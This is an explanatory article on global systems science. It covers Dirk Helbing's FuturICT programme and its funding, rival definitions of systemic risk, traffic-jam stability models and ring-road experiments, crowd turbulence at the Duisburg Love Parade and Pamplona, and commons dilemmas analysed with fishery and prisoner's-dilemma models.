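# Global systems science: modelling commons dilemmas, segregation, conflict and cascading failures

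## What is global systems science?

Global systems science is a research programme on worldwide social, economic and technical systems, such as finance, energy supply, the internet and epidemics. Its researchers use data, models and theory to study how the parts of these systems interact. Researchers in Europe proposed it between about 2010 and 2013. Its best-known advocate is Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich, a physicist by training who works on social systems.

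The programme's central claim is that unstable interactions cause tragedies of the commons, segregation, conflict, revolutions, wars and the cascading effects that end in disasters. Helbing made this claim in a speech in Maribor, Slovenia, on 16 May 2012. The speech is the appendix to his *Introduction* (2013), the opening paper of a journal issue on his project FuturICT.

The outcomes on that list look different from each other. In a tragedy of the commons, each user of a shared fishery or pasture gains by taking more, but their combined use ruins it. In a segregated city, groups live apart. In a cascade, one failure makes others more likely, as when an overloaded power line fails and its load shifts to the next line. Economists, sociologists, political scientists and engineers have mostly studied these problems separately. If Helbing is right, the problems have the same kind of cause, and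 one set of methods could work for all of them.

The speech offers little proof. Helbing described the papers in that journal issue as reflections on what science could or should do, not progress reports. His claim is best read as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it has to come from work on each outcome.

### From components to interactions

Helbing wants people to explain failures by looking at the interactions between a system's parts, rather than looking for a faulty part, as they usually do, such as a reckless driver, a greedy banker or a broken switch. His example is dense traffic on a circular road. Every driver tries to keep moving, but a jam eventually forms. He calls a situation like this, which gets out of control even though everyone is doing their best, a systemic instability. He thinks the change of view may be as hard, and as fruitful, as the move from an Earth-centred to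 a Sun-centred picture of the planets.

The change matters because it points to different remedies. Better driving will not prevent traffic jams that occur even among careful drivers, but a different rule for how cars follow each other might. Helbing gives the example of cutting a cake. If the person who cuts it takes the first piece, that piece will often be the biggest. If the same person has to take the last piece of the same cake, the pieces will be equal.

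The general idea is older than Helbing's programme. Systems thinking goes back at least to the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy in the 1930s. In *global system dynamics and policies*, Bishop and Baudains give the now common definition of a complex system as one with many interdependent parts, whose overall behaviour nobody can fully work out from the behaviour of the parts alone. They hold that connections shape some broad features of a system more than the details of its elements do, but that researchers also need to find out when a system is sensitive to what particular elements do.

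### The basic vocabulary

The ring road illustrates most of the terms. A *network* is a set of units, called nodes, connected by links. Here the cars are the nodes, and a link runs from each car to the one behind it, whose driver is watching. *Coupling* is how strongly the state of one unit affects another, such as how hard a driver brakes when the gap ahead shrinks. *Feedback* occurs when an effect acts back on its cause. One driver brakes slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and the wave travels round the ring until it reaches the first driver again. Feedback can damp or amplify a disturbance.

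An *equilibrium* is a state that persists as long as nothing disturbs it. In one equilibrium on the ring, all cars travel at the same speed and the same distance apart. With few cars on the road, this equilibrium is stable, meaning that a wave of braking dies away. If cars are added one at a time, the waves start to grow at some density. That density is a *tipping point*, a value at which a gradual change in some condition abruptly changes the system's behaviour. The resulting jam is *emergent* behaviour, a pattern of the whole that no single part has. The jam can move backwards along the road while every car in it drives forwards.

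Helbing's *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, published in *Nature* in May 2013, describes complications that arise in larger systems. Many systems have several equilibria, and the one they reach depends on where they start. When coupling is strong, changes may happen faster than people can react, and extreme events are more common than they would be under a bell-shaped curve. Helbing also lists trends that push systems towards instability: growing size, thinner safety margins, denser networks and a fast pace of innovation. People pursue most of these because they bring benefits at first. Judging how close a particular system is to its tipping point also requires measurements of that system.

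### Ordinary risk and systemic risk

Risk analysts often express a risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the damage it would do. A house worth €300,000 with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a year carries a risk of €300 a year. An insurer with many such houses can plan on that figure, because a fire in one town does not start a fire in another. This approach has worked well. In *Things are different today*, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) credit insurance and safety rules with much of the improvement in safety in industrial countries. They note that fatal accidents at work in Germany fell from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014.

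Systemic risk, in Helbing's definition, is the risk of failures that depend on each other, so that a local failure can spread through a whole network. A little arithmetic shows how much this changes. Take 100 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year through troubles of its own. If the firms are independent, one failure a year is the average, and the chance of six or more in the same year is about 1 in 1,900. Now suppose that any single failure brings down all the others. The chance that at least one firm fails through its own troubles is

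$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63,$$

and this is now the chance of losing all 100. An inspector who examined the firms one by one would find the same 1 per cent in both cases. Multiplying probability by damage still works here, provided that someone applies it to the network as a whole. Real networks lie somewhere between the two extremes, and much of the research on cascades is about finding out where.

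Helbing adds the term hyper-risk for cases where different kinds of network depend on each other, as energy, water, food and finance networks do.

### FuturICT and the money that followed

According to *The FuturICT Knowledge Accelerator* (2010), the first outline of Helbing's project, the call for a very large research effort on society came out of an OECD meeting in Erice, Sicily, in October 2008, a few weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. In the same period the European Commission was funding a smaller project, Global System Dynamics and Policies, which reviewed how systems modelling could help with decisions on climate, energy and economic risk. Carlo Jaeger, a partner in that project and then chair of the European Climate Forum, told its conference in Brussels in April 2010 that "we know astonishingly little about global systems", and he thought it very dangerous to believe otherwise.

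Steven Bishop, co-author of that project's final report, later coordinated FuturICT, with Helbing as scientific coordinator. They entered it in a contest for research "flagships" that the Commission had launched in 2009. Each winner could expect €1 billion over ten years, half from the Commission and half from the participants, as Abbott reported in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds* (2013). FuturICT (2012) reported about 2,000 supporters and offers of more than €90 million in matching support. The project proposed three instruments, for which global systems science would supply the theory: a Planetary Nervous System to collect data on the state of the world, a Living Earth Simulator to run "what if" scenarios, and a Global Participatory Platform to open both to the public.

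FuturICT was one of six finalists but did not win. On 28 January 2013 the Commission announced that the two winners were Graphene, a project on a new material, and the Human Brain Project, on computer models of the brain. *Flagships of Science*, on the Commission's research portal CORDIS, lists them with the other finalists. Three months after the announcement, Helbing's article in *Nature* presented global systems science as work that the FuturICT community was already doing.

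The European Commission did fund the field on a much smaller scale, setting aside €10 million for global systems science in its 2014–2015 work programme, against €89 million each for Graphene and the Human Brain Project. The call, in CORDIS's *Global Systems Science (GSS)*, suggested grants of €2 to 3 million, enough for perhaps three to five projects. Each project had to choose one problem area, such as financial risk, pandemics or the growth of cities, and combine theory and data tools with ways for citizens to take part in policy. One of them was DOLFINS, a project on how the financial system could serve society better. IMT Lucca (2014), an Italian graduate school, announced that the project would run from March 2015 to February 2018.

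FuturICT returned as FuturICT 2.0, which ran from February 2017 to December 2020, according to ERA-LEARN's *Large scale experiments and simulations for the second generation of FuturICT*. FLAG-ERA's *FuturICT 2.0* (2016) puts its total funding at about €2.6 million, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the sum FuturICT's founders had sought. Nobody has therefore built the full programme of 2012, so it can be judged only by smaller projects and by research that others did for their own reasons.

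### The Global Climate Forum's version

A second group, centred on the Global Climate Forum in Berlin, used the same name with different aims. Jaeger was its leading figure. The Forum coordinated a successor to the earlier EU project, which CORDIS describes as a three-year plan to work out, with decision-makers, what they needed to know about global systems, what researchers already knew and where they were struggling. The answers were to become a research programme. The project included open conferences in Brussels in November 2012 and June 2013. The second was held to discuss "a possible research program" (Global Climate Forum, *Second Open Global Systems Science Conference*, 2013). That year Jaeger, Jansson and colleagues published *GSS* (2013), a book subtitled *Towards a Research Program for Global Systems Science*.

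In the announcement of the first meeting, the Global Climate Forum's *First Open Global Systems Science Conference* (2012), the organisers listed energy, water and food supply, the internet, finance, climate policy, military forces, spreading diseases and the scientific community as the systems they had in mind. They proposed only to borrow whatever methods were useful for such systems, and rejected "the failed pursuit for a single unified science".

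The CORDIS description of CoeGSS, a later computing centre for the field, gives the subject as "the risks and opportunities involved in global coordination problems". In a coordination problem, each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. For instance, countries gain from sharing a reserve currency, but the best currency for each depends on which one it expects the others to use. Strictly speaking, this differs from a tragedy of the commons, because no country gains by leaving a currency that all the others use, whereas a fisher gains by taking more than the rest. The Forum evidently uses "coordination" loosely, to cover both, since its list includes climate policy, where countries are tempted to let others bear the cost.

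Renn and colleagues, including Jaeger, later developed this strand's own account of systemic risk. They found the existing definitions too vague or too broad. The OECD had called a risk systemic if it affects the systems on which society depends, without saying how large the effect must be. The economists George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott had defined systemic risk as the risk that a whole system breaks down, with most of its parts failing together. Renn and colleagues point out that this definition also covers the death of an animal, the bankruptcy of a single firm and the lighting of a match.

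Renn and colleagues base their alternative on the financial crisis of 2008. They argue that global systems go through long calm periods until slow changes from outside, in this case globalisation, private debt and inequality, bring them to a bifurcation point. At that point several futures are possible, and small random events determine which one occurs. People face a systemic risk if they believe that some of these possible futures would be catastrophic. A future is catastrophic for a person who would not accept it in exchange for any amount of some other good. Some people would give up coral reefs for enough economic growth, but others would not for any amount.

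The objection about the match also applies to Helbing's definition, since a flame spreads from part to part too. The alternative has a different weakness, which is that it makes the risk depend on belief. Taken literally, it implies that a banker in 2006 who expected no collapse faced no systemic risk, though this was the kind of person who needed a warning. Helbing's definition has the advantage that a modeller can calculate the risk from a network without asking people what they fear. But the judgements that Renn and colleagues build into theirs are hard to avoid when deciding which failures deserve the most effort to prevent.

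The two strands also differ in scope. Helbing's programme includes segregation in a single city because he thinks the mechanism is the same as in larger failures. Such segregation is not a global system, and the Forum did not list it. In his *Nature* article, Helbing aims at a "grand integration of knowledge", which is close to the ambition the Forum disowned.

The FuturICT outline of 2010 and Renn and colleagues differ less on prediction than they first appear to. The outline expressed the hope that observatories could predict crises, while Renn and colleagues say that detailed prediction is impossible in principle at points of instability and that models should be used to compare scenarios. But Helbing wrote in 2013 that the outcomes of some strongly coupled systems would be unpredictable even with all the data in the world.

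### Questions the claim raises

"Unstable" may not mean the same thing for every item on Helbing's list. Smooth traffic is a good state that small disturbances destroy. An overfished sea can be a bad but stable state, because no single fisher has a reason to take less; if anything was unstable, it was the earlier restraint. Wars are even harder to classify. Some may grow out of mutual fear that neither side wanted, but others begin because a government planned them, and in those cases the old search for the faulty part seems to give the right answer. It is unclear how much of each outcome comes from interactions and how much from what particular people want.

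A simulation in which simple rules produce segregation shows that those rules are enough to produce it. Historical and statistical evidence is needed to establish whether they did so in a given city, where laws, prices and discrimination also influenced where people lived. The same distinction applies to models of conflicts and cascades, and it affects whether more data would give useful warning of these events or only a fuller account afterwards.

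Helbing reasons that since present interactions cause the problems, changing the interactions can mitigate them. This step from cause to remedy may be the hardest, because someone must know which interactions to change, have the power to change them, and foresee how people will respond to the new rules. *Measuring, modeling, and managing systemic risk* contains the objection that natural-science methods and analogies from biology are not enough, because they leave out human agency. Banks, governments and fishing fleets campaign against rules, unlike drivers on a ring road.

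## How can a system fail when every part does its job?

The standard test for a systemic instability, like the one on Helbing's ring road, is linear stability analysis. A mathematician starts from an equilibrium, adds a tiny disturbance and calculates whether it shrinks or grows. While the disturbance is small, it changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so that

$$A(t) = A_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

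where $A_0$ is its size at the start and $\lambda$ is its growth rate. If $\lambda$ is negative, the disturbance dies away. If $\lambda$ is positive, it grows, however small it was at first, and the system is unstable. With $\lambda = 0.05$ per second, an error of one centimetre in the spacing of two cars doubles every 14 seconds and would reach a metre in about a minute and a half. The formula stops working once the disturbance is large, so it can show that a jam will start but not what the jam will look like.

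### Cars on a ring

The optimal-velocity model is a rule for how one driver follows another. It gives a car's acceleration as

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,[V(h) - v].$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $h$ is the distance to the car ahead (from front bumper to front bumper), and $V(h)$ is the speed the driver wants at that distance. The constant $a$ measures how quickly the driver corrects the difference between $v$ and $V(h)$. With $a = 1$ per second, a driver going 8 metres per second who wants to go 10 accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Bando, Hasebe and colleagues had proposed the model earlier, and in *Phenomenological Study of Dynamical Model of Traffic Flow* (1995) they reported that it reproduces characteristic features of observed traffic.

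Helbing and Johansson (2008), in *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection of Second-Order Traffic Flow Models*, work out when evenly spaced cars on a ring become unstable. They write each distance and speed as its equilibrium value plus a small deviation, and keep only the terms proportional to the deviations. The curve $V(h)$ then matters only through its slope $V'(h)$, the extra speed a driver wants for each extra metre of distance. Next they try a wave in which every car repeats the motion of the car ahead, shifted by an angle $\theta$. This leads to

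$$\lambda^2 + a\lambda + aV'(h)\,(1 - e^{-i\theta}) = 0.$$

The solutions are complex numbers, because the disturbance oscillates as well as growing or shrinking, and their real part is the growth rate. It passes through zero when $V'(h) = a/(1+\cos\theta)$. For long waves $\theta$ is close to 0 and $\cos\theta$ close to 1, so these waves become unstable first, and the condition for instability is

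$$V'(h) > \frac{a}{2}.$$

Traffic is unstable if drivers respond strongly to distance but take too long to change speed. A driver who is slow to brake ends up too close to the car ahead and has to brake harder than its driver did.

For example, let $V(h) = 5\,[1 + \tanh((h-10)/5)]$ metres per second, an S-shaped curve that rises from a crawl in bumper-to-bumper traffic to 36 km/h on an open road. Let $a = 1$ per second, so that the critical slope is 0.5, and let the ring be 230 metres round.

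- With 11 cars, the distance is 20.9 metres and the slope is 0.05. The ring is stable, and even the slowest-fading wave halves about every minute and a half.
- With 22 cars, the distance is 10.5 metres and the slope is 0.99. The ring is unstable, and the fastest-growing wave doubles about every nine seconds.

All the drivers follow the same rule in both cases. If they adjusted their speed twice as quickly, the critical slope would rise to 1.0 and the 22 cars would just manage to keep flowing. Very dense traffic can also be stable, because everyone crawls and a little more room hardly changes anyone's preferred speed. Helbing and Johansson find that traffic is prone to instability at medium densities. *A Saturation-Based Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flow Dynamics* (2025) shows the same contrast in simulations of a related model. Cars that started at 97 per cent of top speed stayed close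 to it, while cars that started at 46 per cent developed stop-and-go waves.

### What happened with real drivers

*An accident?* (2008), on the news site Phys.org, describes how the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to cruise at 30 km/h. The track had no junction, hill or narrow stretch. The cars flowed evenly at first, but then a jam formed in which cars briefly stood still. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the jam took roughly ten minutes to appear.

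The group could not locate the threshold for jams by testing one density, so they moved to a 314-metre ring in an indoor baseball stadium and varied the number of cars. Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, report 19 sessions with 10 to 40 identical cars. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams occurred from 28 cars upwards, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The clearest jam moved backwards at about 20 km/h, as jams on real expressways do. Expressway traffic becomes unstable at a lower density, about 0.025 cars per metre, but it moves three times as fast and drivers therefore need about three times the distance between cars. Allowing for that difference, the two thresholds roughly agree.

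The result's one weak point is the first day, when speeds did not become more uneven as the researchers added cars, even with 40 on the ring. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extreme caution among the drivers and left that day's main sessions out of the analysis. Their explanation fits the model, since cautious drivers have a different $V(h)$, but they decided to exclude the sessions after seeing the data. The explanation also implies that density alone does not determine whether a jam forms.

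With 28 to 30 cars, free and jammed flow both occurred at the same density. Physicists call such a state metastable, meaning that the flow survives small disturbances but not larger ones. Linear stability analysis misses this danger because it considers only small disturbances. Helbing (2010), in *Systemic Risks in Society and Economics*, lists three ways systemic failures start. Conditions may push a system past its tipping point, one large shock may hit a metastable system, or several small shocks may coincide.

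The ring experiments show that traffic jams can form without a bottleneck, which refutes the claim by some traffic engineers that every jam has one further down the road. Bottlenecks still matter, and Helbing notes in his *Nature* article that jams mostly start at known ones. On a real road, then, the instability often explains why a minor obstacle has such a large effect, and removing the obstacle may still be sensible.

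### How forces add up in a crowd

Drivers influence each other through what they see, but people in a dense crowd also push each other without meaning to. Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues (2014), in *Saving Human Lives*, model each person as a disc seen from above. People who do not touch exert no contact force. Two people who do touch push each other apart with a force

$$f = k\,(r_1 + r_2 - d),$$

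where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their radii, $d$ is the distance between their centres, and $k$ is the stiffness of their bodies. With the stiffness used in the simulations, 5,000 newtons per metre, two people squeezed together by two centimetres push with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram sack.

At low density almost all these forces are zero. At high density everyone touches several others and passes on any push they receive. If ten people in a row each add 50 newtons, the last one passes on 500. The pushes come from changing directions, so people cannot brace against them. When someone falls, the people around the gap lose their support on that side but are still pushed from behind, so they fall too. Those at the bottom of the pile may suffocate.

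Helbing and colleagues call this irregular motion crowd turbulence and expect it above four to seven people per square metre, depending on body size. Stop-and-go waves appear at lower densities, above two to four. In their simulation of 360 people in a corridor with a bottleneck, the sizes of sudden displacements followed a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large displacements were far more common than under a bell curve. The exponent, which describes how quickly large displacements become rare, was 1.95 in the simulation and 2.01 in observations of real crowds. The model almost entirely omits people's intentions at such densities, so it shows that contact forces are enough to produce this pattern, though other mechanisms might also do so.

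Real data on such crowds are scarce because they are hard to collect. According to *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, early work on footage of Hajj pilgrims on the Jamaraat Bridge near Mecca showed both stop-and-go waves and movement in many directions at once.

### The Love Parade

On 24 July 2010, 21 people died and more than 500 were injured at the Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg, Germany. *Crowd Disasters as Systemic Failures* (Helbing and Mukerji, 2012) reconstructs the day from public documents and videos, of which volunteers had collected more than 500. Visitors had to reach the festival ground through a tunnel and up a ramp, and most people leaving used the same route.

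By mid-afternoon a queue had formed at the top of the ramp. From 15:50 the police formed three cordons, one on each side of the tunnel and one halfway up the ramp. The tunnel cordons gave way under pressure at about 16:14 and 16:21, while the ramp cordon held. People then arrived from both directions and could not get out. Videos show crowd turbulence from about 16:34, and many people had fallen by 16:48. The first reports of deaths came at 17:02.

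Newspapers blamed mass panic, or people falling from a narrow staircase beside the ramp. Helbing and Mukerji found little support for either explanation. People mostly began climbing fences and poles when the crowd was already dangerously tight, and people were trying to calm those who screamed and offering them water. The victims died of suffocation, and most lay between the staircase and the tunnel rather than beside the staircase. Helbing had suggested crowd turbulence as the likely cause directly after the disaster, so he was partly testing his own conjecture, but the videos are public and others can check the timeline.

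### Circles in Pamplona

Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, studied a crowd that they could observe safely and repeatedly. Each July, more than 5,000 people pack into a square in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival. The researchers filmed them from balconies in four different years. In the hour before the opening, the average density rose to almost six people per square metre and reached nine in places.

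At about four people per square metre (4.0 ± 0.5), the crowd's motion changed sharply. Groups of hundreds of people began to drift together in roughly circular paths, completing each circuit in about 18 seconds. No music or signal set this rhythm, which was slower than any ordinary body movement. Clockwise and anticlockwise circles were equally common.

The team's theory treats the crowd as one continuous material. Walls and packed bodies push it back towards its starting position, friction slows it down, and people's legs drive it. The driving force tends to line up with the motion, which amplifies any drift, but it also turns away from the motion, which bends the drift into a circle. A linear stability test again gives the threshold. The crowd stays still as long as the strength of the amplification, $\beta$, is below

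$$\beta_c = \gamma + \frac{k}{\gamma_p},$$

where $\gamma$ measures friction, $k$ now measures how strongly the confined crowd springs back, and $\gamma_p$ is the rate at which the driving force fades. The theory does not predict the figure of four people per square metre, which comes from the measurements. It does predict that the time for one circuit grows in proportion to the width of the space. When security staff split the crowd, the width fell from 23 metres to about 10 and 9 metres in the two parts, and both circled faster, as the theory requires. By proportion, 18 seconds at 23 metres becomes about 8 seconds at 10 metres. The researchers already had this observation when they built the theory, so it is not an independent test.

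They also analysed footage from Duisburg, found the same circling at about eight people per square metre, and concluded that "crowd quakes are not turbulent but periodic". This contradicts Helbing's account of irregular pushes. But the evidence is thin. It comes from two clips, lasting 102 and 25 seconds, which were filmed before the deaths and not corrected for perspective. The crowd may have circled first and moved less regularly later.

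The circling is much better established than its cause. In the peer reviews published with *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, one referee praised the measurements but found the theory unconvincing, and suggested that the motion might come from newcomers squeezing in or friends trying to stay together. Another pointed to an experiment with up to 600 people in an area of 10 by 10 metres, which showed no oscillations although the density was well above four people per square metre. This suggests that density is not enough, and that the crowd's size or festive mood may also matter. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026) offers a rival mechanism, in which people keep losing and regaining their balance. Its simulated crowd also moves in circles, each taking about 12 seconds.

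The observation may be enough to improve safety. Gu and colleagues propose that organisers watch live video for slow oscillations, which they could detect while people are still moving by less than the width of a body. Nobody in these studies has yet used the method to prevent an accident.

### Testing Helbing's list of drivers

Helbing's *Nature* article lists twelve drivers of systemic instability, with examples from many fields. The table below compares his examples of five of these drivers with the evidence from traffic and crowds.

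| Driver | Some of Helbing's examples | Evidence from traffic and crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Arab Spring, collapse of East Germany | Experiment: Tadaki and colleagues saw jams with 28 cars but not with 25 |
| Positive feedback (a change reinforces itself) | Over-fishing, tax evasion | Experiment: small differences in speed grew into jams on the ring |
| Delay | Phantom traffic jams, blackouts | Model: the experiments varied the number of cars, not the drivers' reaction times |
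| Strong coupling | Financial crisis, epidemics | Simulation: contact forces reproduce the pattern of displacements in crowds |
| Loss of reserves | Systems tuned for maximum throughput | Partly experiment: near the critical density, the same ring could flow or jam |

The listed drivers overlap. In the traffic model, most of them appear in a single inequality, $V'(h) > a/2$. The slope $V'(h)$ is the coupling, $1/a$ is the delay, and the threshold is the density at which the inequality starts to hold. When it holds, positive feedback follows. The ring experiments therefore support a single mechanism that combines several drivers, but they cannot show how much each driver would matter alone.

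The table offers an analogy for the political examples. Nobody can rerun East Germany in 1989 with slightly less discontent, and it is unclear what would correspond to $V'(h)$ or $a$ in a revolution. A threshold may well have existed, but historians would have to find it in evidence about protesters and the state. Helbing also points out that this instability led to a better situation, so an unstable system is not always a failing one.

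The evidence that systems fail because they lose their reserves is mixed. Helbing reports that roads and railways break down shortly after they reach their greatest throughput, which fits the ring experiments. He also argues that managers are tempted to cut safety margins after long periods without accidents, and restore them only after a disaster. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements of how often it happens.

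### Was nobody to blame?

Helbing writes in *Nature* that crowd disasters often arise without foolish or malicious acts by individuals. One objection is that this excuses the people who planned the Love Parade in Duisburg, and much of the evidence for that objection comes from Helbing and Mukerji's own study. The regulatory authority had warned that the ground was too small, and some officials discussed cancelling the festival. Duisburg was a cultural capital that year, and the view that the festival would make the city more attractive prevailed. On the day there was no working loudspeaker system, although the rules required one, and the organisers said that their link to the police had no working radio or mobile phone.

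In his report, the crowd-safety expert Keith Still calculated how many people the ramp could carry. Fences had reduced its usable width to 10.59 metres, which allows about 52,000 people an hour at a safe rate of 82 people per metre per minute. The organisers had planned for 145,000 an hour in both directions between 17:00 and 18:00, which would have needed a width of 29.5 metres.

Helbing and Mukerji reply that the narrow point was not where people died. Actual flows stayed well below the planned level, and no queue formed at the fences until the police began to control the flow there. They conclude that many factors had to combine, and they leave questions of responsibility to others. Their reply weakens the claim that the fences caused the disaster, but planning for almost three times the safe flow was a fault whether or not it proved fatal. The missing loudspeakers also delayed the evacuation.

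So not every part of the system did its job at Duisburg. The visitors largely did, but they could neither see the danger nor stop the pushing. Planning and policing left so many people packed together with no way out, and a crowd that dense can become unstable and kill people without anyone intending harm. Organisers who know the threshold for this instability are more responsible, because they can foresee what will happen above it.

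The crowd at the opening ceremony in Pamplona crosses the same threshold every year, yet nobody has reported a serious injury there in more than a century, according to Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025). The article suggests that the layout may explain the difference, because side streets around the square let people escape when the pressure rises. The ramp in Duisburg had walls on both sides and a cordon across the middle.

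## When do people ruin a resource they share?

Shared pastures and fisheries are a harder test of Helbing's claim that interactions are at fault than dense crowds are, because each user gains by taking more, while nobody in a crowd gains by passing on a push. The biologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in his 1968 *Science* article *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He described a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the income from it, but the damage from the extra grazing falls on all the herders, so each keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's main subject was population growth, and he wanted societies to solve such problems through "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and legal limits.

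The economist H. Scott Gordon had worked out a more exact version for fishing 14 years earlier. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) argued that most of what people call overexploitation happens because the sea's resources yield no economic rent, the income left after paying for boats, fuel and labour. While a fishing ground still yields rent, another boat can make money by joining, and each new boat lowers the catch of the rest. Boats stop arriving only when the average boat just covers its costs, and by then the rent is gone. A single owner would stop adding boats earlier, once another boat would add less to the value of the total catch than it costs.

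Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's version "widely influential but conceptually flawed". Hardin blamed free will in a world of limited capacity and proposed coercion as the remedy, whereas earlier economists, including Gordon, had looked at property rights. Hardin's argument does not automatically apply to a pasture that a village owns and closes to outsiders, even though the pasture has many users.

### How much do the users lose?

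A simple game puts numbers on Gordon's argument. Suppose that $n$ users fish the same water, that user $i$ spends $e_i$ days at sea, and that all their days add up to $E$. More fishing leaves fewer fish, so a day's catch is worth $a - bE$. A day at sea costs $c$. User $i$ then makes a profit of

$$e_i\,(a - c - bE).$$

If one owner controlled the fishery, the best total would be $E^* = (a-c)/2b$. Selfish users instead choose their own days, taking everyone else's as given. Each adds days until $a - c - bE - be_i = 0$. The last term is the loss a user causes to their own catch, and the much larger loss to the others does not appear. If all users are alike, each spends $(a-c)/\big(b(n+1)\big)$ days at sea, and nobody can gain by changing alone. Compared with the best level, total effort and total profit are

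$$\frac{E}{E^*} = \frac{2n}{n+1}, \qquad \frac{\text{profit}}{\text{best profit}} = \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

| Users | Effort, compared with the best level | Share of the best profit that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 89% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 33% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 4% |

Two users lose little of the profit they could have earned, but ten keep only a third of it. With very many users the profit disappears, which is Gordon's result.

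Users can lose most of the possible profit without badly depleting the fish. In this model, the stock settles at a fraction $1 - bE/a$ of its natural size. If a day at sea costs 60 per cent of what it would earn in an unfished sea, ten selfish users leave 64 per cent of the natural stock, which is above the 50 per cent at which such a stock grows fastest. If the cost is only 20 per cent, they leave 27 per cent. They lose two thirds of the possible profit in both cases, but they badly deplete the stock only in the second. Better engines or a fuel subsidy can therefore lead users to deplete the stock by making fishing cheaper.

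The game also assumes that users choose once and ignore each other's reactions. People who will fish the same bay for thirty years can make their restraint depend on whether their neighbours show restraint too, and then much better outcomes are possible, though not certain.

### Restraint as an unstable state

The same dilemma can also take the form of an instability. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Helbing used a version in which two cooperators get 6 points each and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. Let $x$ be the share of cooperators in a large population whose members meet at random. On average, a cooperator earns $6x + (1-x) = 1 + 5x$ and a defector earns $7x + 2(1-x) = 2 + 5x$, which is 1 point more whatever the value of $x$.

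If people tend to copy whoever does better, the share of cooperators follows what biologists call the replicator equation, in which it changes in proportion to the difference in earnings:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\big[(1+5x) - (2+5x)\big] = -x(1-x).$$

A population consisting only of cooperators stays as it is, because there is no defector to copy. But if a small share $y$ defects, $y$ grows at a rate of about $y$. In the stability test used for traffic, this is a growth rate of $\lambda = 1$, so full cooperation is unstable. Starting from 1 per cent defectors, half the population defects after 4.6 units of time and 99 per cent after 9.2. Average earnings fall from almost 6 to about 2. Full defection is stable, because a lone cooperator earns 1 while the others earn 2.

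Helbing's word "unstable" therefore fits restraint but not overuse. Restraint is unstable because defecting earns an extra point, so a remedy has to change either that reward or who meets whom. Quicker reactions would help on the ring road, where the cause is different, but quicker copying in the dilemma only speeds up the collapse.

### What happens when people have more links?

Helbing's simulation in *Nature* keeps the rewards and changes who meets whom. It has 100 places in a circle, each linked to its four nearest neighbours, and the computer adds further links at random. Fifty agents occupy half the places, and all of them start as defectors. The computer picks agents in random order, and each one goes through four steps:

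1. It plays the prisoner's dilemma with its direct neighbours.
2. With probability 0.5, it moves up to four links away, to the empty place where it would earn most if nobody else changed.
3. It copies the neighbour who earned most in the first step, if that neighbour earned more than it did.
4. It changes its behaviour at random with probability 0.1.

Adding links to the circle at first raised the share of cooperators, but adding more past a threshold lowered it. Helbing averaged 100 runs for each density of links, which is the fraction of possible links that are present. The circle without extra links has 200 of 4,950 possible links, a density of 0.04.

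A likely explanation is that cooperators do well when they live together. If an agent's score is the sum of its points from each neighbour, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 18, while a defector with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour earns 9. Random changes produce the first cooperators, and moving helps them find each other. A few extra links probably make this easier. With many links, however, all agents become neighbours, and defectors can exploit all the cooperators at once. If all 50 agents were neighbours, each defector would earn 54 points more than each cooperator, however many cooperators there were.

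The simulation shows that the pattern of contacts can determine whether cooperation spreads, even if the rewards stay the same. It does not show that dense networks always destroy cooperation, because Helbing reports only one set of payoffs, one size of network and one rule for copying. His agents can also leave bad neighbours without losing anything, which people in a fishing village cannot do. Each new link both gives agents more neighbours and shortens the paths through the network, and the simulation does not separate these effects. Nobody has shown where a real network would lie on the curve.

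Experiments with people give the idea partial support. In *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) varied the number of neighbours each player had and the ratio of the benefit of a cooperator's help to its cost. Cooperation lasted when this ratio was greater than the number of neighbours and decayed otherwise. Helbing's payoffs amount to a benefit of 5 for a cost of 1, so by this rule cooperation could survive with up to four neighbours. But the players in this experiment could not move, so the rule may not apply to Helbing's simulation. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 people play on two large networks of very different shape and found about the same level of cooperation on both. The number of neighbours may matter more than the shape of the network.

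### Ostrom's answer to Hardin

The main answer to Hardin came from fieldwork. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared pastures, forests, irrigation systems and fisheries that their users managed themselves. Some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries without private ownership of the resource or control by a central government. Ostrom received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

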